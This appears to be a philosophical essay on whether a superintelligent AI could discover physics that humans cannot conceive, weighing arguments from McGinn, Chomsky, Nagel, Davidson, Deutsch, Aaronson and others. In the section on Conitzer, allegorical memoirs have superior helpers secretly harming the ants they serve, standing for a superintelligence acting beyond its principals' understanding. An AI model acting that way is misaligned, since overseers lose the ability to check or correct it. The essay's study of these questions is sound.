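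Laplace knew that his rule suits only people who know nothing else about the matter. In a passage quoted in *Rule of succession*, he says the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow are "far greater" for someone who sees what governs the days and seasons. Nobody has a theory of understanding as good as Laplace's theory of the solar system, but people know a good deal about how humans differ from beetles.

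Humans are also not a randomly chosen species, because only a species able to count others and wonder about their limits can raise the question. Suppose that a mind above some threshold of intelligence can understand anything that has an explanation. An investigator just above that threshold would look at a million species below it and find them all limited. An investigator with limits of its own would find the same, so the count is not evidence for or against a human limit.

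### Science as strings of symbols

Wolpert also argues from the form of human science. People write every theory, proof and table of data as a finite string of symbols, the same form as a sentence in a human language. He asks whether people are lucky that reality fits this form, or whether they notice only the part that fits. He gives the example of ants, which communicate by laying trails of scent. If ants had a science and recorded it in scent, they would find that all their knowledge fitted into trails, but they could not tell from this how much they had missed.

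He is right that people cannot discover what strings leave out by examining the science they already have. Still, finite strings can describe a great deal, including infinite or continuous things. One short equation can cover every possible orbit of a planet around a star. But finite strings cannot describe everything. All of them fit in a single list, shortest first, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every real number. Most real numbers therefore have no finite description of their own. However, no known law of nature depends on picking out one of those numbers, and a measurement yields only a few digits.

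If some part of reality could not be described in finite strings, the limit would apply to ordinary computers as well as people. A digital computer stores everything as a string of zeros and ones, so an AI running on one could not write that part down either. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert ends the popular version by suggesting two ways around the limit, which are contacting an alien intelligence or building a "hyper-computer" to investigate what its makers cannot comprehend.

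Wolpert's last question is whether understanding reality might require constructs that people cannot conceive of, just as a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, cannot conceive of a question. These constructs would be as fundamental as questions and answers. Nothing in the history of science excludes this. But a paramecium has no nervous system and shows no sign of conceiving of anything, so its limits tell us little about whether a creature with many concepts is missing one that matters as much. The dog is a better comparison, because it seems to have some concepts and lack others.

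Wolpert's essay is itself a finite string of symbols in a human language, so one might ask how it can be about things that such strings cannot express. He answers by appealing to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of mechanical rules rich enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. Gödel did this with ordinary finite reasoning, so people can use strings of symbols to establish what certain strings of symbols cannot do. In the same way, a person can say that some things are inconceivable to everyone without describing any of those things.

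This answer clears the essay of contradicting itself, but it provides no evidence for the limit. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that a formal system cannot prove, and people can understand the statement and see that it must be true if the system is consistent. Wolpert offers no comparable example, and his proposed limit is on what people can comprehend rather than on what a system can prove.

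### Quality superintelligence and Conitzer's ants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses animals to explain what a superior mind might be like. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* lists the three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and need not be faster than people or better at the things they already do. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it slightly differently, as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

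Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. A chimpanzee cannot do physics and very likely cannot follow it either. But a person who cannot recognise faces can understand a textbook on face recognition as well as anyone else. Compared with a quality superintelligence, humans might be like the chimpanzee or like this person, so its existence would not by itself imply that any of its discoveries were inconceivable to humans.

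Bostrom also distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. Each form could eventually create the others, so they can all indirectly carry out the same tasks. Human civilisation is a modest collective intelligence, and it might build a quality superintelligence that solves problems no person could. But building the machine would not by itself enable people to understand its solutions.

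In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores how a very large gap in intelligence would affect people who try to give a superintelligence instructions. He thinks the superintelligence would probably have options that people "could not have dreamed of". Since no human could give an example of such an option, he imagines humans who somehow serve ants, and writes short memoirs for them.

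In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and drop them beside the ant colonies to spear. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would object if they understood, but they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but when a fungus spreads through the colonies, they cannot explain infectious disease. Elsewhere, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal. A later memoir describes a council that gave up asking the ants long ago and now tries to work out what they would want if they could understand relativity.

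These stories vividly illustrate what it would be like to receive useful messages from more intelligent beings without being able to understand the reasons behind them, but they do not show that people are in that position. Conitzer acknowledges this and says he is concerned with AI that is to us roughly as we are to ants. People in the ants' place would also have resources that ants lack. They could record where the anteaters appeared, notice a pattern in the attacks, and begin to suspect their helpers. They would not learn everything the helpers were doing, but they could start to form a theory.

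Conitzer considers the possibility that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, so that a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. He finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending what people understand. That would be enough only if nothing important were fundamentally beyond them, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of this. As possible evidence to the contrary, he mentions that physicists have made little progress in a century towards a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But this lack of intuition, which is presumably what Feynman had in mind, does not put quantum physics beyond human conception.

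### Intelligence without a ladder

Comparisons with ants, dogs and chimpanzees tend to put all minds on one scale, with humans partway up and machines somewhere above. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects this scale. He argues that evolution is not a ladder, because bacteria and cockroaches have been reproducing successfully for as long as our own ancestors have, and are just as highly evolved. He says the same of intelligence, because nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, though he offers no evidence that they are.

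His conclusion goes too far. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs several different skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is much better at the job than the blog post's author, because each of them is better at every part of it. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way. But humans are not better than even squirrels at everything, so if a machine surpassed us in every respect, its relation to us would be unlike ours to other animals.

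Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think such a machine is unlikely. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so two equally reasonable scoring systems could rank the same minds very differently. They call AI a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. They expect AI systems to keep having weak spots even as they surpass people in a wide range of tasks.

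If they are right, the animal comparison is a much weaker forecast, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to place a machine above humans. But the strong claim requires only that some part of physics needs a kind of thought that another mind can have and humans cannot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that every intelligent system, including humans, has blind spots, which if anything makes this easier to believe. Even Kelly expects people to invent new kinds of thinking that solve problems human intelligence cannot solve alone. He compares them to the propeller and the fixed wing, which let people fly in a way unknown in nature.

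An AI with strange, uneven abilities might discover a theory but explain it badly. If physicists then failed to learn the theory, the poor explanation might be the reason, so their failure would be weaker evidence that humans could not conceive of it.

People have found ways around many of their known blind spots. For example, an image-recognition program can mistake one object for another after someone alters a picture in ways the human eye cannot detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images. People cannot see these features, but researchers established that they exist and tested what they do. A blind spot would support the strong claim only if methods like these could not get around it either. An argument about the human mind itself, like the one the philosopher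 Colin McGinn has offered about consciousness, would help show that humans have such a blind spot.

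## Cognitive closure in philosophy and the replies to it

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the human mind cannot solve the problem of how the brain produces consciousness. He starts from how people form concepts, so his argument does not depend on counting species or comparing brains. It also supplied the usual definition of a truth that a mind cannot conceive.

### McGinn's argument

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Closure is usually relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos, for example, cannot understand elementary arithmetic, but people can. McGinn allows that a problem might be closed to every possible mind, and he would not be surprised if consciousness were one.

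McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds like this. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still notice that the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and wonder why, but it would remain permanently puzzled, even though there is an ordinary explanation.

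McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. People could look for this property through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection does not reveal how experience depends on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which show only things laid out in space, and McGinn doubts that his readers can imagine any perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery.

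Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, so McGinn also argues that no amount of neuroscience would lead people to infer the property that explains consciousness. He holds that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. They get the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining much smaller objects of a familiar kind. Even a freer kind of inference, he argues, would introduce only what is needed to explain the data, and physical data about the brain can be explained in physical terms alone.

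McGinn also argues that people cannot form a concept of what echolocation feels like to a bat. A general theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover the bat's experience, and understanding the theory would seem to require that concept. He concludes that people could not understand the general theory, even if they somehow worked out how their own brains produce experience.

McGinn argues that greater intelligence alone would not help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped, he writes, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, a machine would have to form concepts differently from people to solve the problem, not just think faster.

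### Whether the argument carries over to physics

McGinn's other examples are also philosophical. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry list the self, meaning, free will and knowledge in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). But in 1989 McGinn had treated free will as a concept that contradicts itself, which would leave no hidden truth to find.

Most of McGinn's argument does not carry over to physics. It depends on a gap between what people know by introspection and what they know through the senses, whereas in physics both the data and the explanations are physical. The principle that physical data require only physical explanations even implies that physicists can hope to reach the concepts they need. He suggests that the abilities that make people good at physics may also prevent them from explaining consciousness.

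McGinn also makes an exception for mathematics. Mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection, and he thinks a mind that formed all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones might be able to explain consciousness. Physicists already rely on such concepts. For example, quantum mechanics uses a space of infinitely many dimensions, which is not an enlarged or shrunken version of anything physicists have seen.

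McGinn later proposed a more general limit. Vlerick and Boudry report his conjecture that people understand things only by breaking them into basic elements that combine according to laws. If some physics lacked this structure, people might be unable to understand it. Quantum mechanics already fits this pattern poorly, because the joint state of two entangled particles does not follow from their separate states. Physicists can still write down the joint state and test its predictions.

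In a footnote, McGinn remarks that some of the more arcane parts of cosmology and quantum theory might lie only just within human reach. If so, slightly stranger physics might lie outside it. But he gives no argument for where the boundary falls.

### Chomsky and Fodor on built-in limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which are beyond the mental abilities they use in science. The distinction is relative to humans, so another creature might be able to solve our mysteries. Chomsky (2020) argues that the properties of mind that give human thought its scope should also limit the questions people can formulate and answer.

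Unlike McGinn, Chomsky takes a main example from physics. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he describes how Galileo and other seventeenth-century scientists hoped to explain the world as a machine whose parts move one another by contact. They counted a phenomenon as understood if a craftsman could build a device that reproduced it. Isaac Newton's gravity, however, acts across empty space. Newton himself called this "inconceivable" and looked for a physical cause for the rest of his life. On Chomsky's account, scientists gradually stopped hoping for an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories. He thinks gravity's action at a distance may be a permanent mystery for humans.

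The later history of gravity makes this a doubtful example of a limit. Astronomers who could not conceive how gravity worked still used Newton's law to predict the return of Halley's comet. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced instant attraction, which Newton had found absurd, with a curvature of space and time whose changes spread no faster than light. Einstein showed that people could form a quite different concept when the familiar one failed, although he did not restore the world of pushing and pulling that Galileo wanted.

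The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the summary in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he argued that any finite mind has a built-in structure that constrains what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent. His argument does not depend on evolution, so it also applies to machines, though their blind spots might differ from ours.

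But a mind with a fixed structure may still be able to represent a great deal. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine with a general-purpose computer. Both have fixed parts, but the adding machine can do only a few things, while the computer can run any program given enough time and memory. They suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and humans more like the computer. Although this is only an analogy, it shows that Fodor would have to say what structure the human mind has and which truths that structure excludes. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, makes a related objection to McGinn, arguing that someone can accept that the mind consists of specialised modules without accepting that it is closed to any question.

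### Nagel and Davidson

Some philosophers have doubted whether it makes sense to speak of truths that humans could never conceive. Thomas Nagel argues against them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and Edward (2009) reconstructs the dispute in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel's opponents hold that people must be able to conceive of whatever exists with roughly the mental powers they have. They argue that people could speak of anything else only by using very general ideas, such as existence and truth, and that these ideas cover no more than people's more specific ideas of what might exist or be true.

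Nagel replies by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. They would have the ideas of existence and truth but could not understand much of mathematics. If one of them concluded that nothing exists except what they could conceive, they would be wrong. There might also be beings who are as far above ordinary adults as adults are above these people, and adults who reasoned the same way would then be making the same mistake. The example shows that there could be truths humans cannot conceive, but it is not evidence that there are any, in physics or elsewhere.

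Nagel names Donald Davidson as one of his opponents. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the idea that groups might have concepts so different that neither could express what the other believes. He treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that we could not translate at all.

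Davidson asks how we could know that something we cannot translate is a language. To recognise sounds as speech, we must credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do this without translating some of what the speaker says. An interpreter would not solve the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians tell us they are translating Plutonian, which we cannot understand. We would have to ask how we knew they were translating, and might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

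Davidson rejects the suggestion that a scheme counts as a language if it fits the facts, whether or not anyone can translate it. He argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he thinks we have no understanding of truth apart from translation. He appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth, which requires a theory to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half translates the German sentence into English.

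Davidson then considers partial failures of translation. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, they may have misjudged the position of a mast, or they may use the word differently. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, then decide case by case whether a remaining difference is in meaning or opinion. Davidson concludes that no evidence could force us to say that the difference lies in the other person's concepts. But he accepts that we can make sense of a sufficiently local failure of translation if we can translate most of the rest.

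The strong claim that some physics is beyond human conception requires only that people be unable to translate a single theory, which is much less than the completely alien scheme that Davidson rejects. A machine with such a theory could still refer to the same numbers, planets and instrument readings as we do, so people could translate most of what it said.

Edward objects that Nagel never answers Davidson's argument about truth, but he finds a way for both to be right. In his example, a chess player resigns because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A child who knows the rules asks why, and the players explain and demonstrate on the board, but the child cannot follow. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as *king* and *move*. So people may be unable to understand a truth even when someone states it in their own language. Davidson can agree with Nagel that some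 truths are beyond human understanding, while insisting that our language can express them.

If this is right, Davidson's argument guarantees at most that people could write down a machine's theory, not that they could follow it. However, the child at the chessboard, unlike a chimpanzee, could use paper and a lot of patience to work through the opponent's possible replies one at a time and check that each leads to checkmate. The child would then know that the players were right without seeing the position as they see it.

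### Possessing a theory without grasping it

The child would have representational access to the answer but lack intuitive understanding. Vlerick and Boudry base their objection to McGinn on this difference. McGinn concludes that people can never reach the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry argue that his evidence, such as his remark that "the head spins in theoretical disarray", shows only that people find consciousness very hard to make sense of.

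People can find a false theory intelligible, as astronomers did when they placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks the opposite case, in which people might produce a true theory but never find it intelligible. If that can happen, people's bewilderment is poor evidence that a true theory is out of their reach.

This is a little unfair to McGinn, because his account of how people form concepts implies that people could not even state the theory. But one step of his argument depends on intuition: he asks whether any property of the brain that readers can imagine would remove the mystery. Newton's contemporaries would have said no to the same question about gravity. A correct theory of consciousness might also baffle people at first, or permanently. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that their answer to McGinn's argument does not show that the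 human mind can understand everything.

### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success and still disagree about whether anyone understands it. Its central rule is short. The theory gives each possible outcome a complex number, called an amplitude, and the probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. If a particle can reach the same place in two ways, with amplitudes *a* and *b*, and nothing records which way it went, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring:

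probability = |*a* + *b*|².

Suppose that a particle can reach a detector through either of two slits, and that it has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving when only one of them is open. Each amplitude then has a size of 0.1. With both slits open, amplitudes of the same sign add up to 0.2, which makes the chance 4 in 100 rather than the 2 in 100 one would expect. If the amplitudes have opposite signs, they cancel out, so opening the second slit stops particles from reaching the detector at all.

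Experiments confirm such effects, and students learn to calculate them, so people have representational access to the theory, though they lack a familiar picture of an amplitude. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists have not settled which mathematical object represents a physical state. Most use vectors in an abstract space, but some use Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Both methods make the same predictions, so physicists cannot choose between them by experiment.

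Yet physicists do develop a feel for the theory. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, whereas experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they find the mistake, or estimate an answer before calculating it. Analogies help them, and some are very close. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. For waves of any kind, the spread in position, Δ*x*, and the spread in wavenumber, Δ*k*, obey

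Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ ½.

The wavenumber measures how closely the crests are packed. Quantum mechanics adds that a particle's momentum *p* is ħ*k*, where ħ is a constant of nature, and so

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2.

A very short click has no definite pitch for much the same reason that a particle confined to a very small region has no definite momentum. Someone who understands the click therefore already understands a good part of the uncertainty principle.

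Boudry and colleagues expect people to get better at this, since other strange ideas have become familiar. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the ideas of a moving Earth and deadly microbes once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

McGinn replies in *Mysterianism Revisited*, a list of tenets, that people can grow accustomed to mysteries without making them go away, and that understanding a theory is different from understanding what the theory is about. Physicists who are comfortable with amplitudes may just have stopped worrying about what amplitudes are. He is right that familiarity isn't insight, and the choice between vectors and Wigner functions shows that physicists can master quantum mechanics without agreeing on what it describes.

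McGinn also allows that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to people. By that standard, gravity and quantum mechanics are both mysteries, yet physicists have made excellent progress with both. A machine's theory could be mysterious in the same way, and people could still learn it, test it and build things with it. It would be inconceivable only if people could do none of these things, and they can do all of them with quantum mechanics. That success does not show that every theory is conceivable, though, because a theory that people could not even state would not appear in their textbooks.

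### External aids and the burden of proof

Boudry and colleagues argue that pessimists focus too much on a single brain working alone. Writing extends its memory, and instruments turn ultraviolet light and X-rays into something it can see. Computers let people model the whole climate, which nobody could hold in mind. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it between them. People can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, so nobody can say in advance how far they will extend human thought. David Deutsch goes further and holds that, with aids as simple as pencil and paper, people can understand anything that has an explanation.

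Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, but satellite navigation now depends on the theory of curved space-time.

If human knowledge has a limit, they expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each advance taking more effort than the last but no step being impossible. They accept that some theories might eventually become too hard for anyone to grasp intuitively. The growing difficulty could also keep people from *discovering* a theory that a machine found easily, but people might still be able to learn it.

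They conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond humans should show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving it. They say McGinn's position looks modest but requires him to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not match. In an essay for The Conversation, Boudry adds an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to comparisons with animals. A dog can neither find out whether there is a largest prime number nor understand the question, whereas people can ask questions and refine them until they become easier to answer.

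This may not be enough, because a mind like McGinn's Humean one can wonder how a gas behaves but never be able to form the idea of an atom. Dennett's objection also has little force against Martin Rees, who expects the limit to involve a problem that people are not aware of. Boudry replies that nothing can be said about such problems, and that it is arrogant to presume that some will stay unknown for ever. But people can have good reason to believe in things they cannot identify. An editor may be confident that a long encyclopedia contains mistakes without being able to point to one.

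A pessimist could also object that people must still understand the results of every aid with the same kind of mind. A detector can turn ultraviolet light into a picture, but someone still has to form the concept of light that nobody can see. Instruments and notebooks mainly supply data and memory. Mathematics and other people are better evidence for Boudry and colleagues' view, because they can give someone concepts they would not otherwise have had.

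McGinn places the burden of proof on those who deny that human understanding has limits. The human mind must work on some principles, he argues, and it is a substantial claim that those principles let people solve every problem they can formulate. People cannot simply declare that their ability to form concepts has no limit. Boudry and colleagues also ask for nearly impossible proof that no future aid could help, while insisting that nobody can know what those aids will be.

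McGinn claims that one particular problem is closed to humans, so he has to explain what blocks the solution, and he does offer an explanation. Neither he nor Chomsky nor Fodor identifies a comparable obstacle in physics. The vaguer claim that some part of physics may be closed to humans needs much less support, and Boudry and colleagues concede that they cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would require an argument that covers every truth about nature that has an explanation, including those nobody has thought of yet.

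## The argument that humans can understand anything explicable

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has an argument that would cover all such truths if it worked. He presents it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly as a reply to Rees. He claims that people can understand everything, not that they will. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, he told Harris (2016) that nothing guarantees even that civilisation will survive, although he thinks people have the power to ensure it does. He was slightly more cautious in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, where he remarked that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery".

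### Turing machines and universality

The argument starts from a result about computers. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether some mechanical procedure could decide the truth of any mathematical statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that none could. To prove this, they first had to define "procedure" mathematically, as Nielsen explains in *Interesting problems*.

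Turing's definition was an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a limited number of internal states. A table of rules tells it, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end and following two rules:

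- If the square holds a 1, write 0 and move left.
- If the square holds a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. Anyone can write a machine's table of rules as a string of symbols on the tape of a second machine. If the second machine has the right table of its own, it can read those rules and do whatever the first machine would have done. This is computational universality, and it is why a phone can play chess or forecast the weather without any new parts.

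Turing's proof covers only machines of his own type. The Church-Turing thesis is the further claim that these machines can compute anything computable. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) consider the thesis unprovable because it is essentially a definition of computing, but a counterexample could still overturn it. Nobody has found one in almost a century, and every new model of computation has turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

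A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow a table of rules. Turing later argued that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alan Turing*. Deutsch also argues the converse, that a brain can rival any computer.

### Deutsch's dilemma for Rees

Deutsch argues that if people lack speed or memory, they can make up the difference with computers, just as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. Rees may instead mean a difference in kind, which no amount of computing would remove. Deutsch replies that this is another way of claiming that the world is not explicable, and "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He writes that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we need never have given up myths such as that of Persephone, whose yearly stay in the underworld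 was supposed to cause winter.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considers the possibility that aliens have a special part of the brain for concepts that people cannot form. He answers that any part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical and chemical signals, so a person who lacked that part could use a device that computed the same signals.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

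Deutsch relies on two kinds of universality, computational and explanatory. Computational universality is well established. Turing proved it for his machines, and in the 1980s Deutsch extended it to quantum computers. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he concludes that a universal machine can perform any computation that any physical object can. This conclusion depends on quantum theory, which Deutsch expects a better theory to replace. If the new theory allowed something like Wolpert's hyper-computer, machines could exist that compute things no Turing machine can, but no known physics suggests this is possible.

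Deutsch thinks that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained, and that a machine with general intelligence would be one too. This is a conjecture, and he concedes that there might be several levels of explaining ability. He tentatively assumes that there are not, because he knows of no good argument for them.

Computational universality does not imply that humans are universal explainers. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. With a large enough grid it can carry out any computation, yet nobody thinks the grid understands anything. Deutsch similarly told Pinker that a universal machine can run a program for speaking any language but does not come with one. Somebody has to create the knowledge in that program, and creating knowledge is what an explainer is supposed to do.

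Explanation also lacks a definition as exact as Turing's definition of a procedure. Without one, nobody can prove that humans are universal explainers, because it is unclear what the proof would have to cover. Human thought might be universal only for a limited class of explanations, just as a notation that can express every whole number may have no way to write a half.

### A trillion steps by hand

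Suppose that a machine has a theory that predicts the result of an experiment after a trillion operations. A laptop that performs ten billion operations a second would finish in under two minutes. A person who did one a second, without sleeping, would need

10¹² seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 32,000 years.

Even one operation a second is a generous estimate for a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) imagined a typed conversation in which the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

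Deutsch is right that the laptop closes the gap in speed, but people could get the prediction from the laptop, or spend 32,000 years working it out themselves, without understanding why it was true. Someone who simulated a Finnish speaker's brain with pencil and paper would produce good Finnish sentences without knowing what they meant. In the same way, a person could simulate a superintelligence by hand without learning what it understood. Deutsch can hardly object, since he told Harris that a theory's testable predictions are only a tiny part of what we learn from it about the world.

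People can also understand a result without following the computation. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a trillion takes about a trillion operations. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,000,001, and so do the second and the second-last, and so on through half a trillion pairs. The total is therefore

500,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,001 = 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000.

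*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives an example of a problem that people can solve with a shortcut that standard computer programs did not use. People see at once why 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. When Aaronson wrote, standard programs for solving logical puzzles would try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of pigeons.

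Whether people could understand the machine's theory depends less on the length of the calculation than on the length of the explanation behind it. If the explanation is short, people may be able to learn it. If the theory is just an enormous table of correct answers, the machine has no explanation either. The question is harder when the explanation is much shorter than the calculation but still too long for a person to hold in mind.

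People usually understand long explanations by dividing them into parts. A mathematician, for example, proves a lemma, checks it, and from then on treats it as a single step. If every part of an explanation made sense only alongside thousands of others, it could not be divided this way, and humans might be unable to understand it even with a computer to store it. Nobody has given an example of such an explanation from physics or shown that every explanation can be divided.

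### Possible and feasible computation

Universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time and paper. Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that philosophers should care just as much about what is feasible. He says some differences in quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind, and gives the example of reading one 400-page book versus reading every possible 400-page book.

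Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take a hundredth of a millisecond to do *n*² steps and about 40 trillion years to do 2ⁿ.

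Aaronson uses this distinction to explain what it means to know something. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A simple program would eventually find the next prime, yet nobody would say that we *know* it. He suggests that this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first prime, but no method that we can prove would find the next one efficiently. He thinks much of our knowledge is similar, in that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means being able to answer many questions in a reasonable time.

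By that standard, people who could work out a machine's predictions only by hand would know its theory about as well as they know the next prime. With a computer, they would have the answers quickly. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should count as part of human ability when a computer does not, and doesn't settle the question. Both are external aids, so allowing only one would be unfair to Deutsch. But the computer gives people quick answers to questions they already know how to ask, and people who understand a theory well also know what to ask.

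Some computations are out of reach for machines too. Šekrst and Skansi imagine a conference that has rooms for only 100 of its 400 philosophers, some of whom refuse to stay with certain others. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups of 100, not 3 × 10²⁷ as they state. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ groups a second would need about 7 × 10⁷⁰ years to check them all. A superintelligence would also need a better method than checking every group.

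Extra speed helps little with such searches. If each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a machine a trillion times faster than a person can handle only about 40 more choices in the same time, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. On a problem whose work grows with the square of the input size, the same machine could handle inputs a million times larger. A faster mind would therefore far outperform people on some problems and only slightly outperform them on others.

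Aaronson sides with Deutsch on whether there could be minds beyond human comprehension. In his earlier blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he says he has real trouble with the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. No machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond simpler devices. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. He infers that people could still understand a history made by much faster minds if they played it in "extreme slow motion". But the computing threshold alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because simulating a mind is not the same as understanding it, as the Finnish example shows.

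### Weaker and stronger classes of machine

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) uses the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. He starts from a hierarchy of machines, with finite automata at the bottom and Turing machines at the top, in which each class can recognise patterns that the class below cannot. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it cannot check whether brackets are properly balanced in strings of arbitrary length. An automaton with ten states, for instance, cannot keep track of every number of open brackets from nought to ten, because that would take eleven states. A machine that can also add items to a stack and take them off the top can check strings of any length.

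Yampolskiy suggests that people and superintelligent machines are similarly far apart. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion, which would seem infinite to a person. He concedes that people with infinite time would in theory belong to the same class of machine, but says that in practice they do not.

This concession greatly weakens the argument. A machine with room for a trillion items still has a finite memory, so strictly speaking it is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. Machines at the top of the hierarchy differ from those at the bottom by having unlimited memory, and a person with a growing stack of paper comes as close to that as a computer does. The difference between seven items and a trillion may still matter for explanations that nobody can divide up, but the hierarchy provides no evidence that such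 explanations exist.

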